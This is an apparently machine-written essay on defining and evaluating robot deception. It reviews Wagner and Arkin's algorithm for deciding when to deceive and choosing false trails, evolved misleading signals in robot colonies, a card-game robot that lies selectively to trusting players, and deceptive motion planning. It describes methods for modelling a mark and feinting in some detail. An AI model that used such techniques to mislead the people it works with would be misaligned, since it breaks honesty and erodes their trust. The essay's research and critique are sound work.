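# Ethics Frameworks for Deceptive Robots and Their Use for General-Purpose AI Agents

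## What counts as deception by a robot

A robot deceives when its speech, movement or appearance gives a person or another machine a false impression. Engineers sometimes design robots to do this, but it can also happen in robots that nobody programmed to deceive. Ethicists need to settle what counts as deception before they can make much progress on when it is acceptable.

In *Acting Deceptively*, the roboticists Wagner and Arkin describe a robot at a military base that an enemy is about to overrun. If the attackers find the robot, they gain its hardware and any information it carries. The robot can hide down one of three corridors and leave tracks down another. The soldier who comes looking for it is the mark, the person or machine that the deceiver hopes to mislead.

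That example belongs to the military strand of the subject, which studies how a machine can mislead an enemy and avoid being misled itself. The other main strand is human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots behave towards each other. Its robots work in homes, hospitals and schools, and the person deceived is usually someone the robot is there to help. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed the experiments in this strand and found no agreed definition of deception among scholars. Some researchers count any display of emotion by a robot as deception, arguing that people take the display for real emotion. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report a similar problem in the related literature on games, where 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms offered no formal definition.

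### Four definitions

Bond and Robinson (1988), in *The evolution of deception*, define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Wagner and Arkin adopted this definition for their robots partly because it doesn't depend on the deceiver's mental state, and they wanted to cover unconscious deception in biology as well as deliberate deception. They divide deception into five steps. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, the mark receives it and interprets it, and the interpretation influences what the mark does. Three of these steps involve the mark, so the deceiver has to suit the trick to the mark. Colour camouflage, for example, does nothing against a robot that sees in infrared. Because the communication only has to "tend to" benefit the deceiver, a trick that usually works is still deception when it backfires. A falsehood told purely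 for the listener's good seems to fall outside the definition, unless the teller also benefits.

Philosophers usually start with intention. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. The deceiver need not gain anything, but the other person must end up with the false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this definition. Suppose Michael has no view about whether a bridge is safe, assures Gertrude that it is, and turns out to be wrong. Many would say he deceived her, although he did not believe his assurance was false. A robot guide that says a bridge is safe when it has no data about the bridge would be in the same position. Other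 critics add that the false belief must rest on evidence the deceiver has arranged. On this view, someone who implants a false belief by brain surgery has wronged the victim but not deceived them, and a hacker who rewrites a robot's memory has not deceived the robot.

Danaher argues in *Robot Betrayal* that all this is hard to apply to machines, because whether robots have intentions, beliefs and desires is one of the things they are accused of deceiving us about. His own definition does not require these mental states. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to such a signal, and when this serves an ulterior end of the robot or a third party. He adapts this definition from the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose theory dealt with speech, and extends it to gestures and human-like features. As worded, his definition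 does not require that the signal fool anyone.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues kept intention and belief but defined both in ways that a computer could check. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the definition of deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally brings about T's decision, T's belief about the proposition is false, and S does not share that belief. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after seeing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after seeing that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if it chooses its policy because of that outcome, so that it would be content with a different policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

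The worked example is a bluff, a signal that overstates the sender's strength, resolve or bargaining position. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only it knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller bluffs because defending scores 2, while an honest retreat would be attacked and score 1. The target spares a defender because its expected score is 0.9 for sparing and 0.1 for attacking.

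The signaller is weak in one game in ten. In that game the target holds back, as it would if it saw that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends the target to hold back, because if that were guaranteed, the signaller would retreat and collect 3. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its type, so its conduct shows no belief about its type.

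The target may not have been deceived at all. If it knows the signaller's policy, it learns nothing from seeing a defence, and its estimate of the chance of strength stays at 90%. The signaller has withheld information that an honest policy would have supplied, which looks closer to hiding than to lying.

| Definition | What the deceiver does | State of mind | Who must gain | Must the mark be wrong? |
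|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Robinson | Sends a false communication | None needed | The communicator, as a rule | Not stated |
| Traditional philosophical | Causes a false belief by any means | Intention, and knowledge or belief that it is false | Nobody | Yes |
| Danaher | Uses a signal against the expectations attached to it | None needed | Someone whose ulterior end it serves | Not stated |
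| Ward and colleagues | Causes the mark's decision | Intention and belief, both read off behaviour | Nobody, though intention rests on the agent's own utility | Yes |

### Hiding the true and showing the false

The deception theorists Bell and Whaley divide deception into hiding the true and showing the false, and Esposito and colleagues apply this division to robots. A robot can hide something by masking it so that nobody sees it, by repackaging it as something else, or by dazzling, which obscures it through confusion. It can show the false by mimicking somebody, by inventing an alternative reality, or by decoying, which draws attention elsewhere. The robot in the overrun base does both at once when it masks itself in one corridor and decoys the soldier down another.

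On the standard definition, which *Lying and Deception* (Fallis, 2010) discusses, people lie when they say something they believe to be false and intend to deceive by it. Several philosophers now dispute that lying requires an intent to deceive. A bluff is a false show of strength, with or without words. A feint is a movement or action that suggests a false intention. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, displayed troops in one place while it prepared its real attack out of sight.

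Concealment means actively hiding a fact, capability or intention, without necessarily asserting anything false. Omission means failing to mention something or leaving a mistake uncorrected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can lie by omission, because a lie needs an utterance. It is less clear whether one can deceive by omission. If I hide part of the newspaper so that you never hear of a distant earthquake, some philosophers say that I have deceived you. Others, including Mahon, reply that I have kept you ignorant, and that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. On this stricter view, a robot that doesn't mention its camera deceives its owner only if the owner comes to believe, or continues to believe, that there is no camera.

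Agreed play is hard to classify. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines two hardened negotiators who each know that the other routinely misstates his limits. Neither vouches for what he says, so on Carson's account neither lies, and if neither believes the other, nobody is deceived either. But someone who plays poker against a bluffing robot may still misjudge a hand. The traditional definition counts that as deception to which the player has agreed. Danaher's second condition suggests that it isn't deception, because a bluff in poker violates no expectation. The first description seems better, because the player's agreement explains why the robot did nothing wrong, and we lose that explanation if we say the robot deceived nobody.

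### Camouflage, misleading truths and malfunctions

Wagner and Arkin illustrate the five steps with a grasshopper whose body has come to look like rock and moss. Predators see the colours and conclude that no grasshopper is there. Bond and Robinson's definition counts this as deception, but the traditional one does not, because the insect intends nothing. If a robot is painted in camouflage, the traditional definition treats whoever chose the paint as the deceiver, and so does Ward and colleagues' definition, which applies only to something the agent decides. A robot that chose its own colours to suit whoever was searching for it could satisfy both definitions. Danaher counts physical appearance as a possible signal, but it is not obvious what expectation looking like moss would violate.

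A true statement can also mislead. The Encyclopedia's example is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which he said in the hope that people would conclude there had never been one. Philosophers call this a palter. Three of the definitions cover it because they depend on the mark's belief or on whether the signal misleads. Bond and Robinson's covers it only if "false communication" includes what an utterance suggests as well as what it states. That broader reading is surely right for robots, because a rule against false sentences alone would let a machine mislead people with carefully chosen true ones.

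A definition of robot deception may be too broad if it includes malfunctions. Suppose a fault makes a robot's display read "fully charged" when the battery is nearly flat, and the owner believes it. Most philosophers would say that the robot misled the owner without deceiving her, though a minority, following Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow unintentional deception. Danaher's definition excludes the fault because the false reading has no ulterior purpose. Bond and Robinson's definition usually excludes it too, because a robot that unexpectedly loses power does not benefit from the false reading. But their definition might count the fault as deception if it happened to keep a worn-out robot in service.

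*AI Deception* offers useful criteria for definitions of deception that don't require intention. Chen and colleagues would treat a falsehood as strategic if it becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, recurs in similar situations and strengthens over time, and demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. A stuck display fails the first criterion because it would read "fully charged" whether or not anyone stood to gain.

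### Robots that evolved a false signal

The hardest case comes from an experiment in which nobody programmed the deceptive behaviour and the robots had very little that could be called a mind. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes colonies of ten robots bred in a physics simulation. Each colony foraged in a three-metre-square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, by the shade of the paper underneath. A robot gained one point for each 50-millisecond cycle it spent at the food and lost one for each cycle at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that signalled that it had found food risked losing its place.

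A neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot. The strengths of those connections made up the robot's genome and were random at first. The researchers bred from the best fifth over 500 generations, with mutation and recombination. They varied whether colony members were clones or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, along with control colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

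In three treatments the lights raised performance. Among clones under colony-level selection, for instance, robots came to signal near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. In the fourth treatment, with unrelated robots and individual selection, colonies scored worse than colonies with no lights. The robots tended to light up far from the food in every run, and in 17 of the 20 runs the others still moved towards the light.

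To explain why robots would approach a light that misleads them, the researchers suggest that the robots first flashed at random. Because successful robots crowd around food, most of the blue light came from there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Once that habit had spread, a robot could reduce competition for the food by flashing somewhere else. A further experiment supports the first part of this explanation. When the researchers forced robots to flash at random, the robots did evolve an attraction to blue. The attraction also weakened over the last 200 generations of the deceptive treatment, as one would expect if following the light had stopped helping. Evolved controllers behaved the same way when the team loaded them into real robots.

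In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) returned to unrelated, individually selected robots and found that they evolved to hide information, whereas the first study had emphasized signalling. The information carried by the blue light peaked at generation 16, then fell as robots stopped flashing near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed there. The light still carried some information, because as it became less informative, other robots responded to it less and a robot lost less by flashing near food. Selection against flashing therefore weakened before the behavior disappeared.

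The robot's flashing is deception under Bond and Robinson's definition, because the light misleads and the robot that emits it gains. It is deception under the traditional definition only if we are ready to credit a network of 30 connections with intentions. Ward and colleagues' version gives the most curious result, because it depends on what counts as an agent. Sahbane and colleagues take an agent to be a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A single robot here has a fixed network and would go on flashing regardless, but the breeding population would adapt over generations. So if anything in the experiment meets the standard for an agent, it is probably the lineage and not the robot.

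### Whose deception is it?

Esposito and colleagues hold that a robot cannot technically deceive but can be an instrument of deception, and that only the humans who develop it are responsible for the consequences. The 16 studies in their review were bound to fit this view, because the review included only behaviour that resulted from purposeful programming and excluded anything accidental or emergent, so every case had a programmer who could be held responsible. Floreano and colleagues chose the scoring rule and the crowding in their experiment and can fairly be held responsible for both, but none of them programmed the false signal.

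The instrument view also combines a claim about who deceives with a claim about who is responsible, and one can be true without the other. We hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite without denying that the dog bit someone. Likewise, someone could hold manufacturers liable for every deception their robots commit and still attribute some of those deceptions to the robots themselves.

Danaher does not think it outlandish to say that a robot has goals, since even a simple algorithm has an output that it "aims" to produce. He allows that a sophisticated robot might learn deceptive goals while pursuing some other end, but he expects that the ulterior motive will more often belong to a designer or manufacturer. He therefore wants people to ask whose motives any deceptive robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Roxane falls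 in love with a man who does not exist because Cyrano writes her love letters on behalf of the handsome Christian.

The tracks left by the robot in the overrun base clearly serve its principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts, and the soldier following them has no reason to expect otherwise. The user of a companion robot, however, may think she is its principal when its signals in fact serve the company that sold it to her. And if Danaher is right that a robot could come to have deceptive ends of its own, there will be cases in which the robot deceives on its own behalf, with no principal behind it.

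## A test for when deception pays a robot

Before it hides, the robot in the overrun base has to recognise that misleading the soldier would help and work out which false trail he will follow. Wagner and Arkin wrote an algorithm for each task, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They published the first algorithm at a conference in 2009 and both in *Acting Deceptively* in 2011. The algorithms are for robots that need to deceive only occasionally. Wagner and Arkin accept that a robot built for covert operations might deceive constantly, and that in many other jobs a robot should never deceive.

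### Interdependence and correspondence

Both algorithms represent an encounter as an outcome matrix, a table that lists what each party can do and how much each gains or loses for every combination of choices. Game theorists use the same table. Wagner and Arkin took their interpretation of it from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed to describe how people affect each other's rewards.

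Interdependence is how much one party's outcomes depend on the other's actions. It runs from 0, where the other party's choice makes no difference, to 1, where a party's own choice makes no difference on average. Correspondence is how much the same outcomes are good for both parties. It runs from −1 for pure opponents to +1 for perfect teammates.

The formulas appear in an earlier paper by Wagner and Arkin (2008), *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*. Suppose that each party has two choices. Let *a* be the difference that the robot's own choice makes to its average outcome, and *b* the difference that the other party's choice makes. Let *c* be the difference between the averages of the table's two diagonals, which picks up effects that depend on the combination of choices. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the same three numbers for the other party. Then:

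interdependence = (b² + c²) / (a² + b² + c²)

correspondence = 2(aB + bA + cC) / (a² + b² + c² + A² + B² + C²)

In Wagner and Arkin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 12. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 4 on average, so *a* and *A* are −4. The other player's cooperation raises it by 8 on average, so *b* and *B* are 8. The diagonals have equal averages, so *c* and *C* are 0. Interdependence is therefore 64/80, or 0.8, and correspondence is −128/160, or −0.8.

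According to Wagner and Arkin, a situation "warrants" deception when the robot's interdependence is above a threshold k1 and correspondence is below a threshold k2. The designer sets both thresholds to suit the application. Wagner and Arkin derive the two conditions from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception. If the robot and the mark had the same interests, a true message would serve them both, so a false one implies conflict. If the mark's actions did not affect the robot, the robot would gain nothing by influencing them. Hide-and-seek meets both conditions, with the highest possible interdependence (1) and the lowest possible correspondence (−1).

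To calculate any of this, the robot needs the whole matrix, including what the other party stands to gain. Wagner and Arkin assume that the robot can build the matrix, and they point to earlier work in which a robot learned a partner's outcomes through repeated interaction. An enemy soldier is unlikely to interact with the robot often enough for this to work.

### Choosing the false signal

Once a situation passes the test, the second algorithm selects a lie. Wagner and Arkin illustrate it with a base with only two corridors. If the soldier finds the robot, he gains 10 and the robot loses 10. If he searches the wrong corridor, the payoffs are reversed. The robot has picked the left corridor at random. The true matrix records what will happen given that decision, and only the robot knows this matrix.

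The robot identifies which of the soldier's choices would hurt the robot most, which here is searching on the left. It subtracts a constant from what the soldier would get from that choice and adds a constant to what he would get from any other. Both constants are 20 in this example. The result is the induced matrix, which represents the situation the robot wants the soldier to believe he is in.

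| Soldier's choice | What he would really get | What the robot wants him to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Search left | 10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Search right | −10 | −10 + 20 = 10 |

The size of the constants matters. In an earlier posted version of the paper, Wagner and Arkin set both to 10. By the same arithmetic, each corridor would then seem worth 0 to the soldier, who would have no reason to prefer the wrong one. If the constants are very large, the robot may have no signal convincing enough to produce the required beliefs.

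The robot then needs a model of the mark to predict which signal would bring the soldier closest to the induced matrix. In Wagner and Arkin's three-corridor version, the robot can create fake heat, sounds and tracks, and place each in any corridor. It predicts the soldier's reaction with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some facts make others more or less likely. Here the network treats the robot's location as the cause of the heat, sounds and tracks. If all three point to the right corridor, the soldier should think there is a 93% chance that the robot is there and about a 3.5% chance that it is in each of the others. The robot multiplies the soldier's outcomes by these probabilities, so finding it on the right counts for 9.3 and finding it on the left for 0.3. It repeats the calculation for each signal and chooses the one whose predicted matrix best matches the induced matrix.

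Wagner and Arkin first compared the matrices cell by cell. They then switched to comparing the average outcome of each of the soldier's choices, because only his choice of corridor matters to the robot.

Finally the robot sends the signal, hides, and waits for the soldier to choose. He may not reason as the model predicts. Wagner and Arkin point out that he might know that muddy tracks can be fake, that the robot might know that he knows, and so on without end. Their network represents the location and the three kinds of evidence, but not the soldier's suspicion.

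### What the experiments found

Wagner and Arkin first tested the rule for when to deceive. They filled 1,000 outcome matrices with random numbers and had two simulated agents choose between two unnamed actions in each. Of these situations, 191 met the conditions for deception. In those cases, the deceiver gave the mark a false matrix to choose from. The deceiver scored significantly more on average than an agent that never deceived, whether the mark accepted the false matrix every time or 80% of the time.

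They concede that this may look trivial, since deception tends to benefit the deceiver under the definition they use, but they wanted to know how large the benefit was and how far it shrank when some deceptions failed. The simulation gave the mark the false matrix directly, so it left out the difficult part, which is getting the mark to believe it. Wagner and Arkin also charted only the deceiver's score, so we don't learn how much the marks lost.

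A second simulation tested whether a hider deceives better when it knows more about the seeker. There were eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including none. The hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, and the seeker always answered truthfully. This exchange is unrealistic, but it stood in for what a more capable robot might learn by looking. The hider escaped 78% of the time when it asked no questions and 95% of the time when it asked all three.

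There were three corridors and the seeker could search only one, so a hider that left no signals would escape about 67% of the time. One seeker type in eight had no sensors and could only guess, so if the types were equally common, even a perfect deceiver would escape only about 96% of the time. The fully informed hider therefore did about as well as possible, while the uninformed one did moderately better than a hider that did not try to deceive.

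The last experiment used real wheeled robots and a row of coloured markers along the way to three hiding places. The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers it knocked over. It learned, for example, that if only the red marker was down, there was a 94% chance it had gone to the centre. To deceive the seeker, it drove towards one hiding place, knocked over the markers associated with that place, and then turned off to another. The seeker had learned associations from its own trips, and it searched the place that the fallen markers made most likely.

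The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials, which is weak evidence on its own because a seeker guessing at random would miss it in about 13. Wagner and Arkin chose not to run a control condition because they thought that success against a control might only show that the control was weak. The hider knocked over the wrong markers in seven trials. The seeker found it in five of those and missed it by luck in the other two. In the remaining 13 trials, the hider left the trail it meant to leave, and the seeker went the wrong way every time. A seeker guessing at random would miss 13 times in a row only about once in 200 attempts. So the false trail worked, at least on a seeker that had no reason to expect one.

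### The threshold that had to move

Wagner and Arkin also wanted to show that their rule picks out the situations in which people deceive each other, so they applied it to five standard situations from game theory and interdependence theory. In the cooperative situation, both parties do best by working together. In the competitive situation, whatever one party gains, the other loses. In the trust situation, cooperation is best for both, but a party that suspects the other won't cooperate does better by not cooperating either. In chicken, each party chooses between a safe action with middling results and a risky one with extreme results. The fifth situation is the prisoner's dilemma.

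In the earlier posted version, Wagner and Arkin set k1 at 0.66 and k2 at −0.33. The competitive situation fails the test with those thresholds because its interdependence is only 0.5, yet they mark it as warranting deception.

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Authors' verdict | Passes with k1 at 0.66? | Passes with k1 at 0.49? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No | No |
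| Competitive | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No | No | No |

In a corrected version, labelled "ThresholdFixed", Wagner and Arkin lower k1 to 0.49 and leave the matrices, scores and verdicts unchanged. This removes the contradiction but weakens the table as evidence. They give no reason for choosing 0.49, and its obvious advantage is that it is just below 0.5. If they chose it to produce the verdict they expected, that verdict doesn't support the rule.

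The correction also introduced a smaller error. The new text states that the cooperative situation fails partly because its interdependence is below 0.49, but its interdependence is 0.5. The situation still fails, on correspondence alone. Both versions report that 19.1% of the random situations met the test. A lower k1 lets more situations through, so the figure should have risen if the authors had rerun the simulation. Neither version gives the threshold the simulation used.

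Wagner and Arkin call Chicken a borderline case that depends on the numbers, and say that deception is warranted if the risky action has a much higher payoff than the safe one. With their published numbers, the test clearly rules deception out. The highest payoff alone would have to rise from 12 to 135 before correspondence fell below the test's threshold of −0.33.

Yet a bluff can benefit the robot in Chicken with the original numbers. Two drivers are heading towards each other. Each gets 8 if both swerve, and neither gets anything if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 12. A robot that falsely convinces the other driver that its steering has failed can expect the other to swerve, and so get 12. In the trust situation, the robot does best when both parties cooperate, and an honest promise works well for that. The two situations have identical scores because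 they differ only in the signs of *c* and *C*, which disappear when the formulas square these numbers or multiply them together. The test therefore misses a case in which deception would benefit the robot.

### From profitable to justified

Wagner and Arkin do not distinguish between a situation that warrants deception and one that justifies it. They contend that their algorithm allows a robot "to recognize when deception is justified", but their simulation supports only the claim that deceiving in these situations raises the deceiver's score. Read charitably, "justified" could mean only that deception makes sense given the robot's goals. But anyone who installs the algorithm in a robot will also have to answer to the people it deceives, who are unlikely to accept that as a justification.

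Suppose that neither party in a prisoner's dilemma would otherwise cooperate, so that each gets 4. The robot persuades the mark that cooperating will bring a higher payoff, and then doesn't cooperate itself. It gets 12 and the mark gets 0. This situation passes the test with either threshold, whether the mark is an enemy soldier, a business rival or the robot's owner. Wagner and Arkin defend the result by observing that real prisoner's dilemmas occur in war and police work, where people often do deceive, but this doesn't show that those people were right to deceive or that a robot would be. The test also leaves out an honest alternative. If the robot could give the mark good reason to trust it, both could cooperate and each get 8.

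The calculation uses the mark's interests only to measure how much they conflict with the robot's. As a rule, the more directly the robot's gain is the mark's loss, the more easily the situation passes. The exception is when one party has much more at stake than the other. If the soldier in the two-corridor example has ten times as much at stake as the robot, correspondence is about −0.2 and the situation fails the test. Correspondence is also about −0.2 if the soldier has only a tenth as much at stake, so the exception doesn't specifically protect marks who have a lot to lose.

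The experiments also left out what is usually the main drawback of deceit: people stop believing the deceiver. Every encounter was one-shot, and neither robot revised its view of the other afterwards. Wagner and Arkin had good reason to avoid a contest between learning algorithms, but a robot in a home or a hospital meets the same people every day. Even Floreano and colleagues' simple robots grew less attracted to a light that misled them. Arkin acknowledges in *Robots that Need to Mislead* that sustaining a deception over a longer period would take far more sophisticated models of the mark. A designer could subtract the expected loss of trust from the robot's outcomes before applying the test, but someone would first have to estimate that loss.

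Wagner and Arkin raise the ethical question themselves in *Acting Deceptively*. They call what they built a "potentially unethical capability" and accept that others could use it for "nefarious purposes". Because they expect techniques for robot deception to develop in any case, they urge professional societies and others to discuss "proactively rather than reactively" what regulations or guidelines should constrain designers. Arkin repeated the call in *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, a Georgia Tech press release from September 2010.

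In his later overview, Arkin distinguishes deception in war from deception elsewhere. He quotes Machiavelli's view that deceit is detestable in other things but laudable in war, and warns that serious ethical concerns could arise if the research leaked out of the military domain. Yet *Acting Deceptively* had already proposed civilian uses, such as calming a panicking disaster victim. The algorithm also has no step for checking whether the mark is someone the robot may deceive, under Arkin's distinction or any other.

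The test is best defended as a filter, since Wagner and Arkin call their conditions "necessary but not sufficient". On this reading, a robot that fails the test has no reason to deceive, and one that passes still needs further permission, perhaps from the law, a commander or the mark. Such a filter would be useful. It ruled out four-fifths of the random situations, and a robot that considers deception only when something is at stake will probably deceive less than one without that restriction.

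But Wagner and Arkin say that what the robot still lacks is the ability to produce a false signal that will influence the mark in its favour, not permission to deceive. The conditions aren't strictly necessary either, since the bluffing driver in Chicken profits without meeting them. So the defence describes a better system that someone else could build around the test, and all of the ethics in that system would be in the parts they added.

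### Robots that lie about cards

Another way to fix the test is to change what the robot values. Critics complained that interdependence theory ignores altruism, and Wagner and Arkin report that Kelley replied that a person's outcomes can include concern for others. In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner builds this idea into a robot as a "disposition", which changes the robot's outcomes before it chooses. An egoistic robot keeps its own outcomes, an altruistic robot replaces them with the other party's, and a cooperative robot uses the sum of the two.

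Wagner does not return to the prisoner's dilemma, but the game shows how a robot's disposition can change whether deception is warranted. A cooperative robot would value the four results at 16, 12, 12 and 8. Correspondence then rises from −0.8 to about 0.29, and under the same thresholds the situation no longer warrants deception. The result changes because the designer told the robot to count the mark's outcomes as well as its own, so the moral decision now lies in that design choice. The formulas don't determine how much the mark's outcomes should count, or whether an enemy's should count at all.

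In the same chapter, Wagner extends the approach from false trails to false statements and sorts lies by the kind of matrix they occur in. A polite lie benefits both parties. A white lie benefits the hearer and makes little or no difference to the liar. A bluff benefits the liar and leaves the hearer worse off. Wagner counts only this last kind as deception because he keeps Bond and Robinson's definition. On the traditional definition, a white lie is also deception, so the robot can have reason to deceive someone it has no conflict with.

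He tested the idea on NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot looked at a playing card, a person guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot announced whether the guess was right without showing the card. In the competitive version, the person gained points and the robot lost points whenever the robot said the guess was right. An egoistic robot lied whenever the guess was right, and an altruistic one lied whenever it was wrong. In the cooperative version, both gained when the robot said the guess was right, and both kinds of robot lied whenever it was wrong.

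The robot behaved as predicted in all 20 rounds of each combination. That isn't surprising, since it was following its payoffs and a coin toss determined the person's guesses. The printed scores mistakenly show the altruistic robot winning 10 points a round in the competitive game and the person losing 10, the reverse of what the rules imply. More importantly, the robot had no concept of a lie. False statements were among its options, and it made them when they served the goal it had been given.

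In a harder version of the game, the person could challenge the robot's announcement, and the robot lost points if the challenge exposed a lie. People in orange prisoners' uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green doctors' uniforms 20% of the time. They already knew the card and always guessed correctly, so the robot was lying whenever it told them they were wrong. A robot that learned nothing about its opponents lied every time and finished with −240 points. A robot that learned to predict challenges from a person's clothing finished with −160. It lied in 25% of rounds with people likely to challenge it and in 92% of rounds with people unlikely to.

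Wagner presents this as making the robot better at deciding when to lie, and the robot did score better. But it also lied most to the players who were most willing to believe it.

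## Feints, bluffs and false trails in robot movement

Wagner's card-playing robot misled people with false statements, and the hide-and-seek robot did so with fallen markers. A robot can also mislead people by how it moves. Observers tend to guess where a robot is going, and a robot that can predict their guess can choose a path that makes the guess wrong.

### How a path suggests the wrong goal

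Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing that the robot is not moving towards its actual goal. They assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. If the robot's path so far would be a detour on the way to one goal but a sensible route to another, the observer will favour the second. They write the observer's probability that the robot is heading for a goal G as:

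P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

S is where the robot started and Q is where it is now. C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of getting to the goal from Q and from S. P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching the goal by this path with the cost of going there directly.

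Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from each of two doors, which are 2.4 metres apart. Its goal is the right-hand door, but the observer initially thinks both doors are equally likely. Dragan and colleagues measure cost as the robot's squared speed added up over the journey, but this example uses distance in metres for simplicity. The observer's probabilities then depend only on the robot's distance from each door.

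| Where the robot is now | Distance to left door | Distance to right door | Probability of right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway along the straight line to the right door | 1.97 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 0.6 metres straight ahead, midway between the doors | 1.56 | 1.56 | 50% |
| Halfway along the straight line to the left door | 1.00 | 1.97 | 27% |
| Wide to the left, 1 metre directly in front of the left door | 1.00 | 2.60 | 17% |

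In the last two rows, the robot is equally close to the left door, but the wide path is more convincing because it takes the robot further from the right door.

To plan a feint, the robot starts with the straight path to its real goal and bends it little by little. Each change lowers the probability an observer would assign to the real goal, summed over the whole journey, and a penalty keeps the robot away from obstacles. With only two possible goals, minimizing the real goal's probability is the same as maximizing the wrong goal's probability.

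The formula describes a trusting observer, who never considers that the robot might be trying to mislead. C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the observer's guess doesn't depend on the robot's path so far. After seeing the robot feint once or twice, a person may consider both its path and the possibility of deception.

### Exaggerated, switching and ambiguous paths

Before building the model, Dragan and colleagues asked six members of the public and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. The members of the public mostly used one strategy, and the model can produce versions of that strategy and two others.

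| Path | What the robot does | What the model optimises | Share of the public's paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | Swings towards the wrong goal, then turns to the real one | Highest probability for the wrong goal throughout | 67% |
| Switching | Veers between the two goals | Highest probability for each goal in turn, changing every quarter of the journey | 14% |
| Ambiguous | Keeps to the middle and commits late | Smallest gap between the two probabilities | About 5% |

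In another 7% of cases, people sent the disc straight to the wrong goal, without exaggeration, and then to the right one.

The model predicts that exaggeration will work best because it makes the observer confident in the wrong goal, while an ambiguous path only makes them unsure. Dragan and colleagues tested this online with 313 people, who each watched one path up to one of six stopping points and guessed the goal. The exaggerated path misled the most people, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching one. The ambiguous path did better than predicted because a surprising number of viewers were sure that the robot was "clearly" heading for one side when it was moving straight up the middle.

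An earlier test with 234 people compared the model's exaggerated path with one drawn by an amateur, one by the animator and a straight line. All three deceptive paths misled more people than the straight line. The model performed about as well as the animator, but its smooth curve revealed the real goal towards the end, when 65% of viewers guessed correctly. The amateur's path was the most deceptive at that stage because it circled the wrong goal as if hovering over it, a movement the model could not produce.

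The method also worked in a test where 120 people watched videos of a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. Those who were fooled often reasoned as the formula assumes, for instance that the first movement would have been inefficient if the arm were reaching for the other bottle. When the arm began to turn back, some thought the robot was adjusting its grip or angle. People who have decided what a robot's goal is may therefore miss evidence that they are wrong.

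### How observers adapt

Dragan and colleagues asked six people to deceive with their own arms, and one pointed out that in a game, an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspicious. The last study, which used repeated play, supports this. In it, 51 people each watched the disc make six journeys, guessed the goal halfway through each one, and then saw where the disc really went.

The exaggerated path misled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path misled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was significantly better at misleading people. When there are only two goals, an observer who knows that the robot always points to the wrong one also knows which is right.

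For a third group, the disc exaggerated in the first round and afterwards chose at random between a feint and an honest path that made its goal obvious. Dragan and colleagues took this policy from game theory. The robot has to feint exactly half the time, because an observer could otherwise gain by believing its signals when feints are the minority or assuming the opposite when they are the majority. Over the six rounds, the mixed strategy misled people more often than either fixed strategy, and people were still following the disc's signals in the last round, partly because the honest rounds kept them believing the feints. Dragan and colleagues expect that the advantage would disappear over many more rounds, as people's guesses fell to chance.

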